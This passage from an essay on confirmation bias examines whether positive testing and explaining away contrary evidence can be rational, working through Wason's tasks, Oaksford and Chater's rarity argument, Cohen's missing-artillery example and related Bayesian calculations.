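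A puzzle that the philosopher Carl Hempel raised in the 1940s helps to explain why people might neglect the 7 card. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven". One could therefore test it by checking whether things that aren't black are ravens, and a white shoe would seem to support it. Many philosophers accept that the shoe does support it, but only by a minute amount. Suppose there are a million ravens and ten billion things that aren't black, and that if the hypothesis is false, 1% of ravens are some other colour. Inspecting a raven would then have a 1 in 100 chance of exposing the error. Inspecting something that isn't black would have a one in a million chance, because only 10,000 of those ten billion things would be ravens. Both tests are logically valid, but inspecting a raven is 10,000 times as likely to expose the error.

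In Wason's selection task, subjects choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many choose the vowel and the 2 but leave out the 7, which could refute the rule. Leaving out the 7 can be defended if vowels are rare among cards with odd numbers, because turning it over is then unlikely to reveal a counterexample. But this doesn't justify choosing the 2, because nothing on its other side could refute the rule.

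### Measuring what each card is worth

Oaksford and Chater defended the choice of the 2 by giving subjects a different aim. Their subjects want to know which of two hypotheses is true: that the rule holds, or that letters and numbers have nothing to do with each other. Information theory measures their uncertainty in bits:

uncertainty = −Σ P(h) × log₂ P(h)

The sum is over the hypotheses h. Uncertainty is one bit when two hypotheses are equally likely and zero when one is certain. A card's value is how much turning it reduces the uncertainty, averaged over what might be on the back.

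Suppose that both hypotheses start with a probability of 50%, that 10% of cards have a vowel, and that 10% of the cards with a consonant have an even number. If letters and numbers are unrelated, 10% of the cards with a vowel have an even number too. Turning over the A has a 45% chance of revealing an odd number, which would refute the rule. An even number would raise the rule's probability to 91%. The expected information gain is 0.76 bits.

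Turning over the 2 can provide evidence about the rule, even though it can't refute it. If the rule holds, every vowel has an even number behind it, and 53% of the cards with even numbers have a vowel. If letters and numbers are unrelated, only 10% do. Finding a vowel behind the 2 would raise the rule's probability to 84% and finding a consonant would lower it to 34%, for an expected gain of 0.16 bits. The 7 could refute the rule, but there is only a 5% chance that it will, and a consonant behind it would raise the rule's probability only to 53%, so its expected gain is 0.05 bits. The K has an expected gain of zero because both hypotheses make the same predictions about what is behind a consonant.

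The order matches what people choose, but it depends on the starting percentages. The table compares those percentages with two other sets, calculated in the same way.

| Card | Subjects who turned it | Gain if 10% have vowels and 10% of consonants have even numbers | Gain if the figures are 20% and 50% | Gain if both are 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (vowel) | 89% | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 (even) | 62% | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
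| 7 (odd) | 25% | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| K (consonant) | 16% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both properties are common, the two best cards are the ones that logic recommends. Oaksford and Chater therefore needed what they call the rarity assumption, that people treat the properties in a rule as rare unless they have reason to think otherwise. They argued that most words refer to things that are rare in our surroundings, so people with a lifetime's experience of ordinary rules would reasonably expect the properties in a new one to be rare too. Their example is the hypothesis that eating tripe makes people sick. Most people have not eaten tripe and do not feel sick, so it is sensible to ask someone who feels sick what they ate.

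The cards fit the rarity assumption badly. About a fifth of the letters of the alphabet are vowels and half of all whole numbers are even. These proportions are close to the middle case in the table, where the 7 is worth about six times as much as the 2. Oaksford and Chater reply that how often subjects meet the letters in experience could matter more than the letters' share of the alphabet. This may well explain what subjects do, but it is weaker as a justification, at least by Cohen's limit, because an assumption should give way to what a person already knows, and everybody knows that even numbers aren't rare.

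Other psychologists attacked the standard itself. Jonathan Evans and David Over argued that Oaksford and Chater measured a card's worth wrongly and could not account for some of the data, and Donald Laming argued that a correct Bayesian analysis agrees with logic. In *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996), Oaksford and Chater replied that an equivalent measure avoids the first problem and that a modified model accounts for the data, and they rejected Laming's analysis. They revised the model again in *Optimal data selection*, a later review, and still thought that some version of it explained the task best. Even if they are right, a good fit doesn't show that people calculate information gains. As Oaksford and Chater say, behaviour can suit its surroundings because of learning or instinct, without any calculation.

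### Proofs with several hypotheses

Austerweil and Griffiths (2011), in *Seeking confirmation is rational for deterministic hypotheses*, made a more general case for positive testing. They considered hypotheses that each make a single prediction about the next event in a sequence. They proved that the best policy is then to test the favoured hypothesis's prediction, whether the goal is to gain the most information or to have the best chance of refuting that hypothesis.

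Suppose, for example, that three theories about the next number in a sequence have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and each predicts a different number. If you ask whether the favourite's number comes next, you have a 50% chance of hearing "no" and refuting the favourite. If you ask about the second theory's number, only a "yes" would refute the favourite, and the chance of that is 30%. Testing a rival's prediction can never offer a better chance of refuting the favourite than testing the favourite's own, because the rivals' probabilities add up to the chance that the favourite is wrong.

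The proof assumes that people predict the next event roughly as Bayes' rule requires and test the hypothesis they find most probable. Austerweil and Griffiths supported these assumptions with four experiments. In two, a simple Bayesian model matched people's predictions about number sequences. In the other two, they changed which hypotheses people tested by changing how probable each one was beforehand. But the proof doesn't cover Wason's students, because "going up in twos" allowed countless sets, not just one, and the students were asking which sets were allowed.

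Navarro and Perfors (2011), in *Hypothesis generation, sparse categories, and the positive test strategy*, studied a version of twenty questions in which the learner has to find a rule by asking whether particular items satisfy it. If all the remaining rules are equally likely, the best item to ask about is one that satisfies half of them, because either answer eliminates half the rules. Someone who could keep every rule in mind would have no reason to prefer positive tests.

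People can usually think of only a few rules at a time, however, and most rules are what Navarro and Perfors call sparse, meaning they cover less than half of the possible items. Suppose that 32 rules remain and each covers a tenth of the items. An item chosen at random will satisfy about three of them on average, far short of the ideal 16, so the answer will usually be an uninformative "no". If a learner has four of the rules in mind and picks an item that satisfies all four, that item will satisfy about seven of the 32 on average. This is better but still far from ideal, and with only one rule in mind the improvement is small. Allowing rules to have exceptions doesn't change the general result.

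Navarro and Perfors also explained why the rules people think of should be sparse. The members of a good category resemble each other more than they resemble anything else. The members of a small group, such as mother, father, daughter and son, can be unusually similar, whereas a large group contains so many pairs that their average similarity tends to be unremarkable. People who look for good categories will therefore mostly find small ones.

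Navarro and Perfors's result holds only if the rules the learner has in mind are a more or less random selection of the plausible ones. The 2-4-6 task violates this condition, because the starting example mostly suggests rules narrower than the true one. Navarro and Perfors also expect the advantage of positive tests to shrink as the learner eliminates rules and can keep a larger share of the rest in mind. This fits an earlier finding that people do better if they look for support first and try to refute their hypothesis later.

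*Is the confirmation bias really a bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also argues that testing the favoured hypothesis can save time, an argument it takes partly from the economist Weijie Zhong. In Zhong's model, someone who loses by waiting should look for evidence that would confirm what they already believe, because that belief is the most likely to be true and so the search for proof is likely to end soonest. But the evidence has to be strong enough to justify acting at once. The doctor's blood test for inflammation, which raised the probability of pneumonia from 60% to 64%, would hardly be strong enough.

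### Forgetting the alternative

All these arguments are about which cases to examine, and they depend on the person interpreting the result correctly. The critics' best evidence against the strategy is about that interpretation. A predicted result supports a hypothesis only if it is less likely under the alternatives, and people often don't check whether it is.

In a 1979 experiment by Doherty and three colleagues, students had to decide which of two islands a clay pot had come from, and they tended to ask only about the island they favoured. Doherty's group called this pseudodiagnosticity, because the students relied on figures that could not separate the two hypotheses.

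A student who has figures only for Coral Island can't tell which island the pot is more likely to have come from. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 80% of pots from Coral Island have curved handles and 70% are made of smooth clay. The pot has both features, the features are independent on each island, and the two islands start out equally likely. If the figures for Shell Island are 20% and 30%, the likelihood ratio is (0.80 × 0.70) / (0.20 × 0.30), or about 9, and the probability of Coral Island is about 90%. If the Shell Island figures are 95% and 90%, the ratio is about 0.65 and the probability is about 40%. A third figure about Coral Island wouldn't help the student tell these two cases apart.

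People make a similar mistake when they judge whether one thing causes another. Doherty and K. Falgout showed subjects a series of days on a computer, some with cloud seeding and some without, and let them save records to help decide whether seeding brought rain. Klayman and Ha report that the most common choice was to save only the days with seeding. Someone who does this may learn that it rained on 60% of the seeded days, but can't tell whether seeding helped without knowing how often it rained on the others. The next most common choice was to save the rainy days without seeding as well, and the third was to save only days with either seeding or rain but not both. These three patterns accounted for 32 of the 40 choices in two experiments, and none of them included the dry days without seeding.

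Social psychologists found the same weakness in interviews. Mark Snyder and William Swann asked some subjects to find out whether a person was an extrovert and others whether a person was an introvert. Those looking for an extrovert often chose to ask what the person would do to liven up a party. Even a shy person can answer that, and introverts and extroverts gave similar answers. Klayman and Ha blame the undiagnostic question rather than positive testing itself, because "Do you enjoy parties?" would also be a positive test and a much better one. Their argument is a fair defence of the strategy, but it does less to defend the subjects, who often chose the worse question.

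### A harmless preference and a biased result

In Skov and Sherman's experiments with Gloms and Fizos, people preferred questions that a Glom would probably answer "yes", but this preference didn't make them choose worse questions. Louisa Slowiaczek, Klayman, Sherman and Skov (1992) found that, when interpreting the answers, people don't distinguish enough between a strong answer and a weak one to the same question. For example, 90% of Gloms and 50% of Fizos gurgle, so a "yes" to the question about gurgling raises the probability of a Glom from 50% to only 64%, whereas a "no" raises the probability of a Fizo from 50% to 83%.

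Someone who treats the two answers as equally informative will, on average, become too confident of a Glom. The question leads to the right identification 70% of the time overall, so this person becomes 70% sure of a Glom after a "yes" and 70% sure of a Fizo after a "no". "Yes" comes up 70% of the time, so their average confidence in a Glom after asking is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. That is eight percentage points too high. By Bayes' rule the average should stay at 0.50, because no one can expect in advance that asking a question will, on average, raise their confidence.

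The error would work against the Glom hypothesis if the person asked about exhaling fire, which 50% of Gloms and 10% of Fizos do, because the average would fall to 0.42. But people testing for a Glom prefer to ask about gurgling. This preference is harmless by itself, but combined with a modest insensitivity in interpreting answers, it favours the hypothesis being tested, even when the person has no wish to protect it.

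Kaanders and colleagues (2022) asked participants which of two patches contained more dots, let them look at the patches again for as long as they liked within a time limit, and then asked them to decide again. Participants spent more time looking at the patch they had chosen, especially if they were confident, and this made them more likely to stick with a wrong answer. The effect disappeared when the experimenters controlled how long each patch was visible. Comparing two quantities requires a good look at both, so the argument about rare exceptions does not justify looking longer at the chosen patch.

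### Do people adjust?

Positive testing works well when the thing being investigated is uncommon, the hypothesis covers about the right number of cases, and the tester knows how likely the result would be if the hypothesis were false. It works badly when the hypothesis is too narrow, when the thing being investigated is common, or when missed cases do more harm than false alarms. Someone who chose tests with these conditions in mind would have a much better claim to be reasonable than someone who used positive tests everywhere.

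Klayman and Ha thought that people mostly use the strategy by default and may be unaware of the conditions under which it works well, because it works well enough that they rarely have to think about them. They did find some signs that people adjust, such as testing more widely when they had plenty of tests and no pressure to answer quickly. In a study of personality questions by Yaacov Trope and Miriam Bassok, people preferred positive tests only when the trait was extreme, such as being extremely rather than fairly polite. An extreme trait probably covers fewer kinds of behaviour, which is when positive tests have the greatest advantage, but Klayman and Ha considered this evidence only suggestive.

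Versions of the card task about familiar rules provide stronger evidence. Given the rule that anyone drinking beer in a bar must be over 21, most people correctly check the beer drinker and the underage customer. They are looking for people who break the rule, not testing whether it is true, so this doesn't show that they could solve the original puzzle. But it does show that they can abandon positive tests when they know which exception matters. Kris Kirby varied the age on the card, and Oaksford and Chater report that 86% of subjects checked a 19-year-old, 76% a 12-year-old and 71% a 4-year-old. When Kirby warned subjects that they could lose their job for bothering an innocent customer, the figures fell to 81%, 47% and 39%. Subjects took account of both the chance of finding an offence and the consequences of a pointless check, although it is hard to see why so many chose to check the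 4-year-old.

Ryan Tweney and his colleagues made the most successful change to the 2-4-6 task in 1980. They told subjects that every set of three numbers was either a "DAX" or a "MED", instead of telling them that it did or didn't fit a rule. Increasing sets were DAX and all others were MED. Subjects did much better than usual, even though they used fewer negative tests. They treated DAX and MED as two separate rules and looked for examples of each, so a positive test of their idea about MED could reveal that their idea about DAX was too narrow.

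## Can it be reasonable to explain away contrary evidence?

People learn nothing from even a well-chosen test if they dismiss every result they don't like. The doctor may have been doing this when she decided that her patient had come in too early for pneumonia to show on an X-ray. Cohen's 1989 paper is largely a defence of explaining away contrary evidence in this way, and it starts with two studies in which the practice seems least reasonable.

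### Mixed evidence on capital punishment

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, argued that people with strong opinions accept supporting evidence at face value and examine contrary evidence critically. They surveyed 151 Stanford students and chose 48 with firm views on capital punishment, half supporters and half opponents. Each student read about two studies that the experimenters had made up. One found that capital punishment deters murder and the other found that it doesn't. The studies used different statistical methods, and the experimenters varied which method went with which conclusion.

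For each study, the students first saw a card with only the main result and said how it had changed their views, on a scale from −8 to 8. They then read about the method, along with criticisms and replies, and rated the study's quality. The table gives their average answers, as Guess and Coppock (2020) reproduce them. In the last row, a positive number means a shift towards supporting capital punishment.

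| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How well done was the study that found deterrence? | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| How well done was the study that found none? | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing was the study that found deterrence? | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing was the study that found none? | −1.8 | 0.1 |
| Reported change of view after reading everything | 1.5 | −1.7 |

Supporters and opponents had both read one study on each side, and both groups said they had become surer of what they already thought. But when they had seen only the result cards, both reported moving towards whatever the study had found. They moved apart after they read the details and criticisms, which gave them reasons to reject the result they disliked. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, later found the same process in two experiments. People spent longer on arguments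 that clashed with their beliefs, worked harder to refute them and judged them weaker.

Later researchers have confirmed that people rate studies they agree with more highly, but have found much less support for the claim that mixed evidence pushes people's opinions further apart. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial bias in how people judged essays on two controversial issues. They also found polarisation on capital punishment, but measured it by people's own reports of how their views had changed. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that moderate opinions sometimes become extreme after people see mixed evidence, but not often.

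*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock 2018) reports three large survey experiments that found no sign that contrary information strengthens people's existing opinions. One of them repeated the 1979 procedure with 118 people. Each group rated the study it agreed with more highly, by margins that differed from the original by about half a point on average. As in 1979, supporters and opponents reported changing in opposite directions, by 2.58 and −3.06 points. But people may not know how much their views have changed, and Guess and Coppock point out that no replication that compared opinions before and after has found polarisation. The 1979 study also had no control group. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people different amounts of evidence for each side, both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence.

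### Why the ratings alone don't show a mistake

If a thermometer reads 20°C for a talkative patient, the nurse should doubt the thermometer. Our existing beliefs are a legitimate guide to the quality of new evidence, and Bayes' rule shows how far we should rely on them.

Suppose everyone gives a new study a 60% chance of being sound. A sound study always finds the truth, and an unsound one is no better than a coin toss. A supporter of capital punishment is 80% sure that it deters murder, and an opponent thinks the chance is 20%. Both read that the study found deterrence.

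| | Supporter | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence is real, before reading | 80% | 20% |
| Deterrence is real, after reading | 94% | 50% |
| The study is sound, before reading | 60% | 60% |
| The study is sound, after reading | 71% | 38% |

They began with the same opinion of the study's quality and now disagree about it, though neither has made a mistake. Both also become more confident of deterrence. If they then read an equally trustworthy study with the opposite result, they return to 80% and 20%. Guess and Coppock found roughly this pattern, in which people disagreed about the studies but changed their views in the same direction. A rise in confidence on both sides after mixed evidence does need a defence, and the better example of that comes from the Army.

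### Intelligence analysts who grew more confident

In *Expert decision-making in evolving situations*, Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner (1989) gave Army intelligence analysts a realistic battlefield scenario and asked which route the enemy's attack would probably take. The analysts stated their confidence, then reconsidered three times as new reports came in, some supporting their first judgement and some contradicting it. According to Cohen, small differences in the scenario led some analysts to expect an attack in the north and others in the south. Both groups' confidence started high and tended to rise.

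The 1989 article reports that analysts usually recognised contradictory items as contradictory but gave them less weight than supporting ones, often treating them as neutral and sometimes as deliberate deception. Tolcott put it more strongly in a later paper, printed in Collyer (1992), *The 27th International Applied Military Psychology Symposium*, which described an "overwhelming tendency" to see new information as confirming.

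Enemies do plant false evidence, so it was reasonable to consider deception. But an enemy who wanted to mislead the analysts could just as well have planted the reports that supported their first guess. An analyst who suspects deception only when a report contradicts that guess has no good reason to become more confident in it.

Cohen pointed out that one could construct a consistent set of beliefs for any single analyst, or for any single student in the 1979 study. One group might be wrong about what the evidence means, but that would be a factual mistake, not a logical one. He conceded, however, that overall, people's first opinions seemed to have influenced how they read the evidence, and that they might have judged its diagnosticity differently if they had assessed it beforehand.

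### Combining evidence or looking for the culprit

Cohen distinguished two responses to conflicting evidence. Someone who responds stochastically assumes that imperfect evidence will sometimes conflict by chance, so they leave each piece at its original strength and combine them with a formula such as Bayes' rule. Someone who responds epistemically takes the conflict as a sign that one of their beliefs is wrong and tries to find out which. The doctor responds stochastically if she combines the blood test and the X-ray to get 31%, and epistemically if she asks whether the illness has had time to show.

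Combining evidence can give strange results. In an example Cohen took from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, two sources of evidence strongly favour different hypotheses. For instance, one specialist might be 99% sure that a patient has disease A, give B a 1% chance and rule out C, while another is 99% sure of C, gives B a 1% chance and rules out A. If the diseases started out equally likely and the specialists relied on independent evidence, Bayes' rule makes B certain, although both specialists thought it very unlikely. Most people would want to know why the specialists disagreed before treating the patient for B.

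The strange result depends on each specialist having ruled out a disease completely. If each had given that disease a 0.1% chance and their preferred diagnosis 98.9%, B would come out at about 5% and the other two at nearly 48% each. This result is a fair summary of the disagreement, but it doesn't help anyone decide which specialist is right. Cohen complained that combining evidence often leads to bland results like this, from which nobody learns anything for next time.

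Cohen made a slip in another example, but correcting it helps his case. The example has two arguments with opposite conclusions, each resting on two beliefs, and Cohen wrote that a person could be 99% sure of each of the four beliefs without probabilistic incoherence. This is wrong for ordinary probabilities. The four beliefs can't all be true, so their chances of being false must add up to at least 100%, but here they add up to only 4%. Someone with these beliefs therefore has to revise at least one, as the epistemic approach recommends.

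That approach has its own weakness, which Cohen acknowledged. A contradiction shows that some belief is false, but not which one, so the choice of which one to reject can be arbitrary. He wanted people to use probabilities to decide which belief was most likely to be false.

### The missing artillery

In an example from Cohen, an intelligence officer suspects that the enemy is planning an attack. Radar shows trucks moving towards the front line, as she would expect if she were right. She would also expect the enemy to move artillery into the same sector, but she sees no sign of it. Cohen asks whether she must give up her hypothesis, and whether she can still expect enemy troops to try to break through.

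The hypothesis does not predict on its own that she will see artillery. She also needs auxiliary assumptions, the background beliefs required to derive a prediction from a hypothesis. If S is the hypothesis, a₁ to aₙ are the assumptions and B is the sighting of artillery, her reasoning is

(S and a₁ and a₂ and … and aₙ) → B

When B fails to appear, logic tells her that at least one item in the brackets is false, but it could be any of them. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine thesis, after Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine. Cohen listed several assumptions that might be to blame in the officer's case:

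| Assumption | What might be true instead | Does this save the attack hypothesis? |
|---|---|---|
| The radar picked up a real increase in military traffic | The trucks were civilian, or the increase was chance | No, it removes the evidence for an attack |
| More supplies mean an attack | The enemy is resupplying a weakened defensive unit | No, it removes the evidence for an attack |
| An attack would start with artillery | The enemy is doing without it to achieve surprise | Yes |
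| The enemy has working artillery to move | The artillery is unavailable or broken | Yes |
| She would see the artillery | Weather, foliage or camouflage has hidden it | Yes |

An officer who went through the whole list might end up less confident of an attack than if she had applied Bayes' rule. If she considered only the last three rows, she would be misusing the Duhem–Quine thesis, which gives no reason to prefer the excuses that save her hypothesis. Edwards and Smith's experiments suggest that people are prone to this kind of selective search.

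But she can't reconsider everything. In his chapters for the book by Klein and colleagues, Cohen cited Quine's point that people must leave some beliefs unquestioned to evaluate others. Just 20 beliefs, each either true or false, allow more than a million combinations.

Astronomers explained away two odd orbits in the same way and were right only about the first. In the 1840s, Uranus was not quite where Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory, suggested that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also looked wrong, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, and searched for it for decades. It doesn't exist, and Einstein explained the orbit in 1915 with a new theory of gravity. Blaming an unknown planet was reasonable both times, largely because astronomers could look for it. Similarly, the officer could send out a patrol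 or wait for the weather to clear.

### Cohen's calculation

Cohen put numbers on the example to show that a person can lose no confidence after contrary evidence and still obey Bayes' rule. After the radar report, the officer is 90% sure of an attack. She thinks she has a 20% chance of seeing no artillery if an attack is coming and an 80% chance if it isn't. When she sees none, Bayes' rule gives

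(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69

But she may think again. Perhaps the enemy has no artillery available, or she was wrong to assume that she would see it. She may also decide that the trucks were more clearly military than she had thought. Cohen gives her a new set of figures: 99% for the attack before considering the artillery, and 40% and 60% for the chances of seeing none. Now the result is

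(0.99 × 0.4) / (0.99 × 0.4 + 0.01 × 0.6) = 0.985

Cohen rounds this to 0.99 and says that her belief has risen from 90% to 99%. The arithmetic is right, but the missing artillery has not become evidence for an attack. It still counts against one, and lowers her confidence from 99% to 98.5%. The rise comes entirely from the new starting figure, as the other combinations show:

| Chance of seeing no artillery (attack / no attack) | Starting at 90% | Starting at 99% |
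|---|---|---|
| 20% / 80% | 69% | 96% |
| 40% / 60% | 86% | 98.5% |

If the officer changes only her view of the missing artillery, she ends at 86%, a little below where she began. To get above 90%, she has to become more confident about the trucks, though she has learned nothing new about them. She may have remembered something relevant, such as an order that cleared civilians from the area. Otherwise, she has become more confident about the trucks only because the missing artillery counted against her hypothesis.

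Even 86% is too high. If bad weather makes artillery harder to see, it does so whether or not an attack is coming, so it should raise the chance of seeing none in both cases. But Cohen lowers that chance from 80% to 60% when no attack is coming. If the weather instead cuts her chance of seeing artillery by a quarter in either case, the chances of seeing none are 40% with an attack coming and 85% without, and her probability of an attack is 81%. To justify Cohen's 60%, she would need a separate reason to think that the enemy often moves artillery when no attack is coming.

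### Counting the same evidence twice

The officer's original answer of 69% may already include the excuse that the artillery is hidden. Suppose that before looking she thought there was a 20% chance that any artillery would be hidden from her. She was sure that the enemy would move artillery before an attack, and gave it a 25% chance of doing so otherwise. These assumptions lead to exactly Cohen's first set of figures. In 1,000 such situations, she would expect the following:

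| | Artillery seen | No artillery seen |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, artillery would be visible | 720 | 0 |
| Attack, artillery would be hidden | 0 | 180 |
| No attack, artillery would be visible | 20 | 60 |
| No attack, artillery would be hidden | 0 | 20 |

She sees no artillery in 260 of the 1,000 situations. An attack is coming in 180 of them (69%), and conditions would hide artillery in 200 (77%). So she should become much more inclined to believe that the artillery is hidden, but still less confident of an attack.

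She would be wrong to use the 77% to start again. If she reasoned that the artillery is probably hidden, so seeing none means little, and then went back to her original 90%, she would end at 88%. She would be counting the same observation twice, first to conclude that the artillery was hidden and then, with less weight, to judge the attack. An epistemic response avoids this error only if the new assumption has some support besides the result it is meant to explain.

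Under Bayes' rule, a strongly held hypothesis can still survive contrary evidence. If the officer had started out 99% sure of an attack, she would have remained 96% sure and become 97% sure that the artillery was hidden. Samuel Gershman's *How to never be wrong* (2019) develops a Bayesian account of auxiliary assumptions in which a failed prediction most reduces confidence in the beliefs that were least secure. On this account, people can reasonably keep a theory through many failures if they had good reasons for believing it strongly.

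Evidence that looks contrary should sometimes raise confidence. Suppose an officer believes that this enemy hides its artillery before an attack but moves it openly during exercises. She might expect to see no artillery 90% of the time before an attack and 60% of the time otherwise. If she was 50% sure of an attack, seeing no artillery should raise her confidence to 60%. A colleague who also started at 50% but used Cohen's original figures should drop to 20%. Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp showed in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (2014) that Bayes' rule allows people to move apart in this way when their other beliefs lead them to interpret the evidence differently. Tolcott's analysts could use this defence only if they held such beliefs about the enemy before they read the reports, and not if they adopted them afterwards to save their first guess.

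### May people revise their figures after seeing the result?

Cohen's more basic reply to calculations of this kind was that Bayes' rule only requires the beliefs a person holds at one time to fit together, and doesn't govern how they should change. If the officer's final judgement clashes with her earlier figures, she can restore consistency by changing either. He added that people often haven't assessed a piece of evidence before they receive it, so there may be no earlier figures to match.

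Many philosophers and statisticians think that Bayes' rule should govern changes of belief too, and one of their arguments is about betting. Suppose the officer plans in advance to do what Cohen describes. She now thinks the chance of an attack is 69% if she sees no artillery, but she knows that in that case she will become 98.5% sure of one. Today she would sell, for $70, a ticket that pays $100 if the enemy attacks, with the sale cancelled if she sees artillery. If she sees none, she will then buy an identical ticket for $98. The two tickets cancel out, so she loses $28 whether or not the enemy attacks. By adding a small side bet on whether she will see artillery, a bookmaker could make sure that she loses about $7 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

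Cohen cited the philosopher Paul Horwich for the view that a person can avoid a Dutch book and still reassess their beliefs later. This is correct within limits, because the bookmaker can exploit the officer only by knowing in advance how she will change her mind. If the missing artillery makes her think of a possibility that had never occurred to her, nobody could have arranged the bets beforehand, and the Dutch book argument doesn't show that she was wrong to reconsider.

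It does count against anyone who habitually explains away contrary evidence. On the officer's original figures, seeing artillery would have raised her confidence from 90% to 97%. If seeing none raises it to 98.5%, she becomes more confident either way, so she did not need to look. The students and analysts reacted in a fairly predictable direction, which makes their behaviour harder to defend than a single change of mind.

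### How many excuses are too many?

A person who can always blame an assumption for contrary evidence never has to give up a hypothesis. Cohen recognised this danger and required people to drop assumptions that lead to trouble. In his chapter for Klein and colleagues, he suggested that people also keep track of the evidence they have explained away, and start looking for another hypothesis when there is enough of it.

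He didn't say how much is enough, but one way to work it out is to use his figures. Suppose the officer starts out 90% confident of an attack and receives a series of independent reports, each as damaging as the missing artillery on her revised view, with a 40% chance of appearing if an attack is coming and a 60% chance if it isn't. Each report multiplies the odds of an attack by two-thirds. She can plausibly explain away any one of them, but after six her confidence should have fallen to 44%. If she had first raised her starting figure to 99%, it would take 12 such reports to bring her below 50%. If she raised the starting figure again after every report, there would be no limit to how many she could explain away.

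Cohen expected people to keep their beliefs for a while and then change them suddenly, as in Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions. He described a range from "cold" thinking, in which people make small adjustments to fit new data into an existing framework, to "hot" thinking, in which they question the framework itself. He associated hot thinking with Newton, Einstein and Darwin but also with charlatans such as Trofim Lysenko, and he warned that someone who constantly invents alternatives may never reach a conclusion.

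He was too generous to cold thinking in science. One of his examples of "perfectly reasonable" behaviour is adjusting an experiment until it gives the result the theory predicts. Sometimes the equipment is at fault. But if the theory is false and each attempt has a 5% chance of giving the predicted result by luck, a scientist who keeps adjusting and retrying has a 40% chance of getting it within ten attempts. Whether this is reasonable depends on whether the scientist reports the failures and would check the equipment just as carefully after a success.

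Keeping count also requires people to notice that they are making excuses, and Cohen said that reinterpretation may be almost automatic. An analyst who sees a contradictory report as neutral has nothing to add to the count. Tolcott's analysts might have changed their minds if the contradictions had continued beyond three updates. But their confidence was rising, and someone who was keeping count of doubts should have become at least a little less sure.

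### Conclusions that change the evidence

Simon and Read (2023), in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, offer a theory of how such automatic reinterpretation works. They describe a person's beliefs, perceptions and preferences as a network, with positive links between items that support each other and negative links between items that conflict. Each item's level of activation corresponds to how strongly the person holds it. Activation spreads along the links until the network settles into a stable state, where the winning conclusion and everything that supports it are highly active, and the rejected conclusion and its support are weakly active. Simon and Read call this coherence-based reasoning.

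In this process, evidence strengthens a conclusion, and the emerging conclusion also changes how strong the evidence seems. In experiments first presented in 1999, Simon, Pham and colleagues found that people's inferences shifted to fit the decision they were moving towards. The researchers' evidence came partly from changing how favourable one of 12 inferences was.

Simon and Read, like Cohen, regard the process as normal and mostly useful, because it lets people reach a clear conclusion from confusing information. *Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences*, a paper on risky choices, similarly suggests that distorting new information may simplify a decision by removing difficult trade-offs, but can also lead to a poor one. Simon and Read disagree with Cohen about what counts as good reasoning. One of their norms is that reasoning should go only from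 evidence to conclusion, so a prior conclusion should not affect how someone evaluates new evidence. By that norm, Cohen's officer is biased as soon as she lets her belief in an attack change her view of the missing artillery.

Taken literally, the norm is too strict. It would forbid the nurse from doubting the thermometer, and Simon and Read themselves allow that norms may vary with the task. But their theory raises a serious problem for Cohen. In a coherence network, two pieces of evidence can strengthen each other merely because they support the same conclusion. Suppose a detective learns that a suspect had a motive, and then trusts a witness who identified the suspect more than before. Some extra trust is justified, because the witness is now more likely to have been right. But if the detective then treats that extra trust as further evidence of guilt, he has counted the motive twice.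 He has made no new assumption that later evidence could overturn, and he may sincerely believe that the witness seemed reliable from the start.

Cohen's thesis applies best to people who could state their assumptions. The coherence account seems to better describe people whose view of the evidence shifts without their noticing, and it gives much less reason to expect that view ever to shift back. An experimenter who records only final ratings can't easily tell the two cases apart.

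### Can a test be worth doing if it won't change your mind?

Baron and colleagues found that people prefer questions unlikely to change their minds, and this preference poses a special difficulty for Cohen. If people are allowed to explain away a contrary result, they may know before doing a test that they will keep their hypothesis whatever happens. Cohen agreed that it seems irrational to spend effort on such a test.

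He replied that a test can be valuable as part of a series. A person may be able to keep the hypothesis after each result, but if saving it takes more and more assumptions, they may eventually see that it would be simpler to give it up. The earlier tests contributed to this change of mind, although none of them could have caused it at the time.

Ordinary decision theory supports him here. When the doctor is 80% sure of pneumonia, a single blood test has no value, because even a normal result would leave her 62% sure. But if she can do a second test, equally accurate and independent of the first, two normal results would lower her confidence to 39%, and she would change the treatment. This would happen in about 20 of every 1,000 patients. About 12 of them would not have pneumonia and 8 would, so the pair of tests would lead to four or five more correct treatments per 1,000 patients. A formula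 that considers each test alone would miss this small gain.

The doctor gets this benefit only if she still counts the first normal result when the second arrives. If she has decided that the first was a laboratory error and forgotten about it, she will be at 62% again and will explain away the second as well. Tolcott's later work suggests that people may take tests more seriously when they choose them. In his paper for the symposium that Collyer reported on, he wrote that analysts who selected their own information were more likely to pay attention to contrary evidence than those who were given it.

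Cohen also argued that when people's ratings of a question clash with its calculated value, the figures in the calculation may be wrong. This is a fair point when the figures are rough estimates of how someone would interpret an answer, because the person may know things the estimates leave out. The argument is much weaker when the experimenter stipulates the probabilities, as in the problem about globoma and the ET scan.

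Even the ET scan could be useful as part of a series. Of 100 patients, 80 have globoma, which gives a positive scan half the time, and 10 have popitis, which always gives one. If the doctor could repeat the scan, and each result for a patient with globoma were independent of the others, only 5 of the 80 would test positive four times in a row, compared with all 10 patients with popitis. After four positive scans, the doctor should therefore treat for popitis. But the problem allows no other test, so the scan can't be part of a series. The problem also gives the probabilities, so nobody needs to assume them. Anyone who still wants the scan has either not accepted the problem as stated or overvalued the test.

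## By what standard is a judgement an error?

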